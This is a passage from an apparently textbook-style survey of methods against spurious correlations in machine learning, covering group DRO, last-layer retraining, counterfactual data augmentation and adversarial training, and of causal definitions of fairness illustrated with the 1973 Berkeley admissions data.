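| Other topic | 50 of 100 helpful | 10 of 100 helpful |

Product type and sentiment are independent, since half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones are practical. Helpfulness and sentiment are correlated, since 140 of the positive reviews are helpful but only 60 of the negative ones are. Joint balancing removes this correlation by giving a weight of 0.71 to reviews that are helpful and positive or unhelpful and negative, and a weight of 1.67 to all others. But it also makes product type correlate with sentiment, because after weighting, practical reviews make up about 40 percent of the positive reviews and 60 percent of the negative ones. Deleting the arrow from product type to helpfulness in the causal graph would have kept both figures at 50 percent.

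The general formula, with Q for the balanced distribution, is

Q(topic | sentiment) = Σ P(topic | sentiment, helpfulness) P(helpfulness)

where the sum runs over the values of helpfulness. The right-hand side depends on sentiment because helpfulness is a collider. Sentiment also remains useful for prediction. Among practical reviews in the balanced data, about 79 percent of the positive ones are helpful and 70 percent of the negative ones.

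Balancing the data can undermine a penalty added afterwards. For causal data with confounding, the appropriate penalty makes predictions independent of sentiment overall. A predictor that uses only the topic satisfies this in the original data but violates it in the balanced data, so the penalty discourages the model from using the topic. Schrouff and colleagues observed this in their review task. On the original data, medium and strong penalties made accuracy nearly constant across different strengths of correlation. On balanced data, medium penalties made it vary more, and overall accuracy was lower at similar penalty strengths.

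Balancing and penalties combine better in anticausal tasks, where the penalty requires independence given the label. If the feet are independent of the background among animals of one species, they remain independent after balancing. Adding this penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy in the entangled digit task but did harm in the task with the green cross, probably because the model came to rely on the cross alone.

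Real data rarely come with a causal graph, so Schrouff and colleagues tried to infer one from results on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to recognize blond hair, and about half of the women in their data are blond, compared with only 7 percent of the men. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31 to 67 percent, and pretraining the network on other images raised it to 73 percent, still well below the overall accuracy of 87 percent. A penalty on the original data almost equalized error rates between men and women but cut worst-group accuracy to 15 percent. They take this pattern as a sign of another confounder, but the diagnosis is tentative because they found no other attribute strongly correlated with hair color in the balanced data.

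### Training for the worst group

Reweighting can also fail for a reason unrelated to the causal graph. A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, including rare ones it has memorized. Its training loss is then close to zero under any weights, so changing them has little effect. Discarding examples avoids this because the network cannot fit examples it is not trained on. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that increasing network size raised worst-group error under reweighting but lowered it when the researchers discarded examples to balance the groups. On CelebA, a large network trained on the reduced data had a worst-group error of 15.1 percent, compared with 25.6 percent for a small network trained with weights.

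Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, choose the model that minimizes the largest average loss in any group:

minimize max over groups g of the average loss in g

Their algorithm keeps one weight per group and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a training example and compute its loss.
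2. Increase the weight of its group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, then rescale all the weights to sum to 1.
3. Update the model in proportion to the group's weight.

Minimizing the largest group loss also minimizes the largest loss over all mixtures of the groups. These mixtures include data in which the correlation between label and background is absent or reversed, as long as the pictures within each group stay the same. The worst-case training used on Colored MNIST did not protect against such changes in correlation because its groups were whole environments.

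Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but not for new cases. It also needs strong regularization, which stops the network from fitting the training data perfectly. With ordinary settings on CelebA, ERM and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1 percent. With a strong penalty on large parameter values, group DRO reached 86.7 percent, while ERM fell to 37.8 percent.

Sagawa and colleagues then tuned ERM, fixed weights that give rare groups equal influence, and group DRO. They used CelebA and two other datasets. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 training images. MultiNLI, or MNLI, is the collection of sentence pairs with the negation shortcut. Worst-group accuracies, in percent, were:

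| Dataset | ERM | Fixed weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Group DRO's average accuracy was one to four points below ERM's. Most of its gain in worst-group accuracy on the image datasets came from giving rare groups more influence, which fixed weights also do. On MultiNLI, the gain came from adjusting the weights during training.

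### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which background and species always matched. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4 percent on ordinary test images but 94 percent when the birds appeared on a plain gray background. The network could recognize the birds, so its errors came mainly from how its last layer combined the features.

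Their method, deep feature reweighting, first trains a network with ERM on all the data. It then discards the last layer and fits a new one on a small held-out set with an equal number of examples from each group. The new layer is a logistic regression with a penalty that tends to remove irrelevant features. In the experiments, the researchers took the balanced set from the validation data, so the training data needed no group labels.

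| Dataset | Worst group, ERM (%) | Worst group, retrained (%) | Average, ERM (%) | Average, retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

CivilComments is a collection of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not, and its groups depend on whether a comment mentions identities such as "female" or "Muslim".

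Retraining the last layer cannot recover features the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues found this limit using images with a simple digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label, a retrained last layer could not identify the vehicle with high accuracy. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that the method could improve worst-group accuracy on medical data, but the models remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

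### Inferring groups when Z is unlabeled

Someone who suspects that a model relies on a shortcut may have no record of which examples contain it. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh et al., 2024) points out that improving worst-group accuracy without group labels is impossible without further assumptions, because for any imperfect classifier one can define a group that contains only its mistakes, where its accuracy is zero. Methods that infer groups therefore assume that the relevant groups have some detectable effect on a model's behavior.

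Just Train Twice (Liu, Haghgoo et al., 2021) assumes that a briefly trained model relies on the shortcut. In the turtle example, this model would misclassify mainly turtles away from water and tortoises against water. The method repeats the misclassified examples many times in the training data and trains a second model on the result. It needs no group labels for training, but in practice researchers use them in the validation data to choose how many times to repeat the examples and how long to train the first model.

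The published worst-group accuracies for Just Train Twice are 86.7 percent on Waterbirds and 81.1 percent on CelebA. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) got less favorable results when they reran the method in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They tuned 50 settings per method on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. Across the four datasets, Just Train Twice averaged 74.1 percent in the worst group, compared with 73.5 percent for ERM and 76.2 percent for reweighting the labels to be equally common.

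Methods without group labels also struggle when the rare groups are missing from the training data. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) compares ERM with Learning from Failure, which gives more weight to examples that are hard for a deliberately biased network, on two versions of Waterbirds. When the background matched the species in 95 percent of training images, ERM scored 64.9 percent in the worst group and Learning from Failure scored 79.1 percent. When the background always matched, their scores fell to 46.4 and 61.5 percent.

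### Removing harmful examples

Balancing discards common examples at random, although some of them may do far more damage than others. D3M, the method of Jain and colleagues, looks for the damaging ones:

1. For each validation example, estimate how much each training example raises or lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer.
2. Average these effects within each validation group.
3. Combine the group averages into one score per training example, giving more weight to groups with a high loss.
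4. Remove the training examples with negative scores and train again.

The estimates treat the effects of training examples as additive. They come from the gradients of 100 models, each trained on half of the data, so the method takes much more computation than balancing. It needs group labels only for the validation data.

One test of D3M was to classify people in CelebA photographs as young or old, using data with too many young women and old men. Balancing the groups required removing 30,000 of the 50,000 examples and raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7 to 68.5 percent. D3M removed about 10,000 and raised it to 75.6 percent. Many of the examples with the worst scores had labeling errors, such as platinum blond hair marked as gray. On Waterbirds, D3M reached 87.2 percent and last-layer retraining reached 89.0 percent. Last-layer retraining had an advantage there because it trains on the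 validation set, which has 133 examples from the worst group, compared with 56 in the training set.

A variant, Auto-D3M, also infers the groups. It finds the main way validation examples differ in the training examples they depend on, and uses this difference to split each class into groups. Without group labels, it scored 81.0 percent on Waterbirds, compared with 57.9 percent for ERM. On MultiNLI, however, the researchers chose the split by checking which one separated sentences with negation from those without, so a person still had to recognize the shortcut.

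### How much depends on group labels

Idrissi and colleagues' comparison shows how much these methods gain from group labels in the validation data, where researchers use them to choose settings and decide when to stop training. The figures are average worst-group accuracies over the four datasets, in percent:

| Method | Settings chosen with group labels | Settings chosen without them |
|---|---|---|
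| ERM | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Reweighting labels | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Reweighting groups | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Discarding examples to balance groups | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Without group labels in the validation set, every method loses more than ten points, which is more than the gap between ERM and group DRO. Discarding examples loses the least, and Idrissi and colleagues found it seven times faster than group DRO. Recent work still relies on these labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy to select the final version of every model, even for methods designed to work without group labels.

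Scores for the same method also vary widely between papers. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 57.9 percent (Jain and colleagues) to 85.5 percent (Idrissi and colleagues), and Group DRO's ranges from 72.5 percent (Jain and colleagues) to 91.4 percent (Sagawa and colleagues). A lead of two or three points in one paper is therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

With that caution, the older methods remain competitive in recent tables. In *SAGE* (2026), last-layer retraining has the highest Waterbirds score among the established methods, at 92.9 percent, against 89.9 for group DRO and 88.7 for DISC, which uses no group labels. That 92.9 is identical to the 2022 score, so it is probably not a new measurement. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists MAPLE, which learns a weight for each training example, at 91.7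 percent on Waterbirds but 64.1 percent on CivilComments, where group DRO scores 70.0.

These benchmarks also contain plenty of data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO, last-layer retraining and several other methods on small image datasets with very strong correlations, which they also left in the validation data. They ran the methods that need group labels once with true labels and once with labels inferred by clustering maps of the image regions the model relied on. The clustering worked poorly for complex features and very rare groups, and the validation sets had too few rare examples for reliable tuning. Methods based on explanations of a model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. The most consistent of them adds counterfactual versions of the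 images to the training data.

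## Adding altered or generated training examples

Reweighting cannot help if the data contain no tortoises on blue backgrounds. Data augmentation can supply them by adding altered copies of existing examples. For instance, a researcher can cut a tortoise out of a desert photograph and paste it onto water, which imitates an intervention on the background. The new picture keeps the label "tortoise", and the model trains on both pictures.

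It is only an approximate intervention, because the editor changes the finished picture and not the scene in front of the camera. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, give the condition under which the two agree. Let h₁ be the features that depend on the environment, such as color, let h₂ be those that depend on the label, and let f be the process that turns both into a picture. An alteration simulates an intervention if

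alter(f(h₁, h₂)) = f(do(h₁), h₂)

In words, editing the picture must give the same result as changing the scene and then taking the picture. Rotating the image of a handwritten digit meets this condition, since tilting the paper would have produced the same image. Pasting a tortoise onto a photo of water meets it only approximately, since real water would also reflect the animal and change the light on its shell.

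### Random changes of style or background

Someone still has to decide what to alter. Ilse and colleagues automate part of the choice:

1. List some standard alterations, such as changes of hue, rotations and flips.
2. For each one, train a classifier on altered pictures to recognize which training environment a picture came from.
3. Keep the alteration that makes this hardest, plus any that do about equally well.
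4. Train the actual model on the altered pictures with ERM.

They compared this with no alterations and with using the whole list. Accuracies in new environments, in percent, were:

| Dataset | No alterations | Selected alterations | All alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 85.7 | 95.9 | 70.5 |
| Colored MNIST | 17.1 | 74.1 | 65.4 |
| PACS | 67.1 | 74.9 | 58.8 |

The Colored MNIST score is close to the 75 percent that a perfect digit classifier would get, and the alterations were selected using only the training environments. The rotated-digit test is easier than it looks, because random rotation covers every angle, including the one held out for testing. PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, is more informative. The alterations selected for it were all color changes, and most of the gain came from the sketches.

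Using every alteration was worse than using none on two of the three datasets. Ilse and colleagues argue that some combinations destroy features that the label produces. For instance, people and animals in pictures are usually upright, so random rotation removes a useful clue even though it doesn't change what the picture shows. The selection procedure doesn't fully protect against this, because it doesn't check how alterations affect information about the label. Blanking out the whole picture would hide the environment best, but it would also remove every feature that the label produces.

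Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, studied wildlife photographs from 243 fixed cameras, in which some features of the background help identify the species. The number of trees in view is irrelevant, but whether the view shows savanna or rainforest is useful, since wild African elephants do not live in Guatemala. More pictures from the same cameras would not separate the useful features from the irrelevant ones, because each camera's background barely changes. They therefore paste each animal only onto backgrounds from cameras that have also photographed its species, which varies details such as the number of trees while roughly preserving the habitat.

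Such targeted changes raised the best score on new cameras from 33.3 to 36.5 percent. On tumor images from new hospitals, randomly varying the color of the tissue stain raised the best score from 75.3 to 90.5 percent. These gains depend on knowing which details to randomize. In the turtle example, the same rule would keep most sea turtles on blue backgrounds, which helps if the model will be used on images of animals in their habitats but hurts if it will be used on images from aquariums or cartoons.

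### Pairs written by people

Text has no background to cut out. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, therefore reversed the procedure: they had people change the signal, and with it the label, and leave everything else as it was. For movie reviews, the steps were:

1. Sample 2,500 reviews, half positive and half negative.
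2. Ask two crowd workers to rewrite each review so that the opposite label applies, the text stays coherent and nothing changes unnecessarily.
3. Reject failed rewrites (about 2 percent) and keep one rewrite per review.
4. Train on the originals and the rewrites together.

In one review, a worker changed "worst ever" to "wildest ever" in the description of a scene and raised the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. To see why this helps, suppose that 90 of 100 reviews containing the word "horror" are negative. If workers reverse the sentiment of each review but keep the word, the combined data have 100 negative and 100 positive reviews containing it, so "horror" no longer predicts the label, even if nobody identified it as a nuisance factor in advance.

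Kaushik and colleagues compared equal amounts of data, using BERT. Accuracies, in percent, were:

| Training data | Original reviews | Rewritten reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 originals | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| 1,700 originals and their rewrites | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |

The last three columns are the best evidence because those texts came from other sources. Models do well on rewritten reviews partly because they have learned how the workers write, and BERT could tell rewrites from originals 77 percent of the time. Simpler models depended more on shortcuts. A linear classifier trained on 1,700 originals scored 80 percent on original reviews but 51 percent, about chance, on rewritten ones.

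The second task was natural language inference, with the same three labels as MNLI (follows, contradicts or neither). Workers rewrote one sentence at a time to fit each of the other two labels. When the 8,300 training pairs included rewrites, BERT's accuracy fell from 77.8 to 73.5 percent on original pairs and rose from 55.4 to 67.1 percent on rewritten pairs. The whole collection cost $10,778. Unlike the sentiment experiments, the inference experiments included no test on sentences from another source.

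### What a single edit changes and what it leaves alone

Suppose the first sentence of a pair describes a lady next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The second is "The two children near the lady are eating something", which follows from the first. Here are three possible edits to the second sentence. The first edit comes from *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021), and the other two are invented.

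| Edit | Correct label afterward | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| "eating" becomes "drinking" | Contradicts | "Two" now appears with both labels and looks uninformative |
| "eating something" becomes "not eating anything" | Contradicts | The edit adds "not", which already predicts contradiction in such data |
| "children" becomes "boys", to vary gender while keeping the label | Neither | The old label is now wrong, because the first sentence does not mention boys |

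The "drinking" edit is correct, and its side effect is the hardest to notice. Changing "two" to "three" would also have produced a contradiction, so the number matters to the task. But a model trained on this pair alone learns only to compare verbs. It can't distinguish an informative feature that the edit leaves unchanged from a nuisance factor, since both stay the same while the label changes. Joshi and He prove in a simple linear model that editing too few of the informative features can produce a worse model than training without augmentation.

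They then tested this by sorting the inference rewrites by type of edit and training on one type at a time, with 1,400 examples each. Accuracies, in percent, were:

| Training data | Test: replaced words | Test: inserted words | Test: negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewrites | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |

Training on each type of edit improved performance on tests of that type and hurt it on the others. Mixing more types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed improved accuracy on MNLI, which takes its sentences from other sources.

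The benefit also shrank with more training data and a stronger model. Rewrites helped on MNLI only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. With the full training set, they made little difference to BERT, which scored 59.7 percent without them and 60.2 percent with them. They hurt RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained on more text, lowering its score from 73.8 to 70.0 percent. Joshi and He suggest that the stronger model could already learn from the ordinary examples what the rewrites would have taught it.

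Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) had reached a similar result with RoBERTa in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. Adding rewrites to 1,700 original pairs improved accuracy on MNLI, but 8,300 ordinary pairs did as well as 8,300 pairs that included rewrites. One likely reason is that rewrites repeat most of the original wording. The augmented set had about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. Huang and colleagues see no obvious reason to collect rewrites as training data if rewriting an example takes as long as writing a new one, but they still recommend rewrites for testing.

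The rewrites even strengthened one shortcut. Workers often produced contradictions by adding a negation, as in the "not eating anything" edit, so negation words became better predictors of contradiction after augmentation. In Joshi and He's experiments, accuracy on MNLI pairs that contain a negation but no contradiction fell from 63.3 to 55.7 percent.

The sentiment and inference results are compatible because the two tasks require different edits. A review usually shows its opinion in many words, so a worker who reverses the opinion has to change most of them. Two short sentences can contradict each other in many ways, but a worker who edits one to create a contradiction needs to use only one of those ways.

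### Pairs produced by generative models

Language models can rewrite examples more cheaply and with more variety than people can. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated rewrites of reviews that made larger changes than a minimal edit. In some settings, these rewrites were better training data than the human-written ones.

More recent methods aim at particular shortcuts. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes this procedure for inference data:

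1. Find the two-word phrases most strongly tied to one label.
2. Ask a language model to make a small change to the first sentence of a pair containing such a phrase, so that a different label becomes correct.
3. Check a sample of the results by hand.
4. Train on both versions, so that the phrase appears with conflicting labels.

This guarantees balance only for the listed phrases, so other shortcuts may remain. *CoBA* (2025) instead breaks a text into simple statements of who did what to whom, alters some of them, and has a language model write a new text from the result. It finds that data generated to correct one model's shortcuts may not help another model.

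Generated edits can have the same side effects as human edits. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which concerns preference data, warns that a rewrite meant to change one quality of an answer can also change its spurious features.

Image generators also pose a problem because they learn from correlated data themselves. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) points out that a standard generator imitates the joint distribution of its training images and their attached conditions, including any spurious correlation between the two. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) adds that text prompts don't specify causal relationships, so even a small edit can bring unwanted changes. For example, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes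 edits that change a person's hair color and gender together. Using such a tool to add blond men to CelebA would produce more blond women, some of them labeled as men.

Filtering can remove some of the failures. *DDB* (2025) uses a generator to alter selected regions of images, creating rare combinations. It then discards unsuitable results based on an ERM model's predictions and the parts of the image those predictions depend on. The paper reports strong results on several datasets.

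Another remedy is to give the generator a causal graph. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, compare three ways to generate altered medical images. Suppose that age affects a disease, and that someone wants to see a healthy patient's scan with the disease added:

- The deterministic method changes the disease and holds every other variable fixed.
- The undirected method also updates whatever is correlated with the disease, so the patient probably becomes older as well.
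- The causal method updates only what the disease affects, so the patient's age stays the same.

The undirected method would copy the correlation between age and disease into the new data. The deterministic method avoids this, but gives wrong results when the changed variable should affect others. Making the patient older, for example, should raise the risk of disease, and only the causal method raises it because age affects disease. When the changed variable affects nothing else in the graph, the deterministic and causal methods give the same result. Ibrahim and colleagues report that causal generation can bring tangible benefits when the images are used as training data, but it requires a correct graph.

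Even with a correct causal graph, an edit can also change features it was meant to preserve. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) adapted a pretrained generator to follow a causal graph. When they edited only the direction from which an X-ray was taken, separate classifiers detected the new direction in 99.6 percent of images and the patient's original sex in 94.8 percent, but the classifier for fluid around the lungs recovered the original diagnosis in only 72.6 percent. Some of these mismatches may be classifier errors, but any caused by the edit would become wrong labels if the images were used with their original diagnoses to train a diagnostic model. Xing and colleagues nonetheless report that their images helped to detect and reduce a medical classifier's reliance on a shortcut.

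### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces random or hand-picked changes with the most damaging change allowed. It minimizes the average, over the training images, of the largest loss that can be caused by changing each pixel by at most ε. Each round of training first alters an image by repeatedly nudging each pixel in the direction that raises the loss, cutting back any change larger than ε. It then updates the model to lower its loss on the altered image, with the original label.

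Under the causal interpretation, adding adversarial noise is another intervention on a nuisance factor. Faint noise does not change which animal is in the picture, so if it changes the model's answer, the model must have relied on something with no causal link to the label. Adversarial training should then push the model toward features that are causally linked to the label.

The adversarial training objective, however, distinguishes features by how easily small changes can alter them. In a linear model with weights wᵢ, the worst perturbation lowers the score of the correct label by ε Σ|wᵢ|, whatever the causal role of each feature. The colors of sea and sand differ by far more than faint noise can change them. A turtle classifier that uses only the average background color would therefore be as accurate under attack as without one. Adversarial training would not discourage this rule, even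 though the classifier would still fail in the collection with reversed proportions.

Fragile features can also be informative. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) altered images slightly so that a classifier mistook them for another class, and labeled them as that class. To a person, nearly all the labels looked wrong. A new model trained only on these images still did much better than chance on ordinary, correctly labeled ones, so the faint patterns added to the images must carry information about the class. Some of these patterns may even be effects of the class, as the fine texture of a shell is an effect of the species.

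Protection also extends only to the permitted changes. A standard test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and allows each pixel to change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Accuracy without an attack was already close to 100 percent when Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reported a record of about 74 percent under attack, which newer models may since have passed. The researchers estimated that people would score only about 90 percent on the attacked images, because some of the permitted changes make an image no longer look like its original class.

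## Fairness defined by causal paths

In the fall of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44 percent of the 8,442 men and 35 percent of the 4,321 women who applied to its graduate programs. These rates violate demographic parity, but they do not show what caused the gap. Admissions committees may have preferred men, or men and women may have applied to different programs.

The statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues compared admission rates within departments and found no pattern of discrimination against women. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments:

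| Department | Admission rate, men (%) | Admission rate, women (%) | Male applicants | Female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 82 | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63 | 68 | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37 | 34 | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33 | 35 | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28 | 24 | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6 | 7 | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45 | 30 | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments, yet their overall rate was 15 percentage points lower. About half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, while 93 percent of the women applied to the other four. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within subgroups.

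In a causal graph, sex can affect admission directly (sex → admission) or through the choice of department (sex → department → admission). Bickel's conclusion ruled out discrimination only along the direct path. Women may have avoided some departments because those departments treated them badly, but the table contains no evidence about this.

Comparing rates within departments can also mislead. If the women who applied to a department were better qualified than the men, equal admission rates there could be a sign of discrimination. In an exchange with Bickel, the statistician William Kruskal objected that a third variable, such as an applicant's state of residence, might affect both the choice of department and the admission decision. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, allowed for a hidden variable of this kind and concluded that the data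 are not enough to determine whether the decisions were fair.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, moved the question from groups to individuals. A prediction is fair to a person, on their definition, if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Let X be the person's other features and U the noise terms of the causal model. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

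P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other group a′. The left side describes the person's actual prediction, and the right side describes the prediction the same person would have received as a member of a′. This is close to counterfactual invariance, with the protected attribute as the nuisance factor.

An invented example shows the calculation. Let A be 1 for members of a disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. A lender scores applicants on their qualifications Q and on a rating R of their postcode:

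- Q = u₁ − 2A
- R = u₂ − 3A
- Score = Q + R − 0.5A

Group membership lowers the score by 0.5 directly, by 2 through qualifications and by 3 through postcode, or 5.5 in all. Take an applicant from the disadvantaged group with Q = 6 and R = 4, whose score is 9.5. Her counterfactual score takes three steps:

1. Infer her noise terms (abduction): u₁ = 6 + 2 = 8 and u₂ = 4 + 3 = 7.
2. Change her group (action): set A = 0.
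3. Recompute everything that depends on A (prediction): Q = 8, R = 7, and the score is 15.

The lender's score is therefore not counterfactually fair. A score of u₁ + u₂ would be, since it equals 15 in both cases. Kusner and colleagues show that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that A does not affect, which can include inferred noise terms.

Leaving A out of the formula does not achieve this, because the applicant would score 10, still five points below her counterfactual score. Omitting A can even introduce unfairness. Kusner and colleagues describe an insurer that predicts accidents from car color alone. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so the insurer overcharges them. In a linear model, adding race solves the problem, because the regression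 can then subtract the part of the color preference that race explains.

Counterfactual fairness can also rule out a perfect predictor, which equalized odds never does. Suppose prejudiced employers make members of one group more likely to lose their jobs and default on loans. A lender who predicted every default correctly would violate counterfactual fairness, because group membership affects who defaults. Kusner and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the recorded outcome may result from past injustice.

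They tested the idea on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Because they assumed that race and sex affect both earlier grades and exam scores, they could not use any observed features directly. One predictor instead used an inferred variable they called knowledge, and the other used the part of each student's earlier grades and exam score that race and sex did not explain.

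| Predictor | Typical error (root mean squared) |
|---|---|
| All features | 0.873 |
| All features except race and sex | 0.894 |
| Unexplained part of grades and exam scores | 0.918 |
| Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

Making the predictors fair raised the error by about 5 or 6 percent here, but they are fair only under the assumed model, which treats knowledge as independent of race. If unequal schools affect what students know, a predictor based on knowledge would have to change. Kusner and colleagues accept that such assumptions are generally untestable, even with experiments on every variable.

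### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Counterfactual fairness normally blocks every causal path from the protected attribute A to the prediction. Bickel's analysis of Berkeley admissions treated the path through department choice differently from the direct path. Making that distinction precise requires a separate measure of the effect along each path.

Let W be the mediators, the variables on a path from A to the outcome Y. Let Z be the confounders, which are associated with both A and Y but are not effects of A. For a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses the number of prior offenses as a mediator and birthplace as a confounder.

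Write Y_{a₁, W_{a₀}} for the outcome if A were a₁ while the mediators kept the values they would have had under a₀. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), which brings this analysis to text generation, gives the three effects in a form that reduces to the following for people in group a₀:

- Direct effect: E(Y_{a₁, W_{a₀}} | a₀) − E(Y_{a₀} | a₀)
- Indirect effect: E(Y_{a₁, W_{a₀}} | a₀) − E(Y_{a₁} | a₀)
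- Spurious effect: E(Y_{a₁} | a₀) − E(Y_{a₁} | a₁)

The gap between the groups, E(Y | a₁) − E(Y | a₀), equals the direct effect minus the indirect and spurious effects. These two are subtracted because they are defined for the reverse change, from a₁ to a₀. *Fair Enough?* (2023) notes that direct and indirect effects arise after A in the causal order, whereas spurious effects arise before it.

We can roughly calculate the effects from the Berkeley table if we assume that no hidden variable affects both department and admission, which makes the spurious effect zero. Let a₀ be men and a₁ women. If the men had applied to the same departments but been admitted at the women's rate in each department, 51.5 percent would have got in, compared with the actual 44.5 percent. The direct effect is therefore 7 points in favor of women. Women's choice of departments lowers the rate from 51.5 to 30.3 percent,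 an indirect effect of about 21 points.

The direct effect is zero if we start from the women's department choices. Men's and women's admission rates both give 30.3 percent with those choices, so the whole gap of about 14 points runs through department choice. The direct effect averages to zero because department A's much higher rate for women offsets the lower rates for women in departments C and E. Bhadane and colleagues warn about this kind of cancellation and therefore prefer to test for unfairness in each department. Freedman and colleagues weight each department by its total number of applicants and get 43 percent for women and 39 percent for men, a difference between those from the two calculations above.

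### Which paths are unfair?

Path-specific fairness requires the effect of A to be zero only along the paths that someone has judged unfair. For the lender's applicant, the possible requirements give these scores:

| Requirement | Paths removed | Her score | Average gap left between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| No direct effect | Direct | 10 | 5 |
| Path-specific, qualifications allowed | Direct, postcode | 13 | 2 |
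| Path-specific, postcode allowed | Direct, qualifications | 12 | 3 |
| Counterfactual fairness | All three | 15 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the noise terms have the same average in both groups. Suppose instead that members of the disadvantaged group also tend to be younger, for reasons unrelated to how the group is treated, and that being younger lowers their scores by another point on average. The gap is then 6.5 points. Counterfactual fairness would still let the lender use age, leaving a gap of 1 point, whereas demographic parity would require removing the entire gap.

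The equations do not determine which row of the table is fair. A lender might defend using qualifications because they help predict repayment, and a critic might answer that unequal schools produced the difference in qualifications. Postcode is just as contestable. *A review of causality-based fairness machine learning* treats it as a stand-in for race in loan decisions, but an insurer pricing flood damage has an obvious reason to consider a house's location.

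Such choices are moral or legal. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) connects them to business necessity, the legal idea that an employer or lender may sometimes justify a practice that disadvantages a group. In its formulation, someone lists the paths that necessity covers, and the effect along every other path must be zero. The choice also affects accuracy. The review *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) reports that removing direct effects often lowers accuracy only slightly while substantially reducing the gap.

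### Gaps in intensive care and in income

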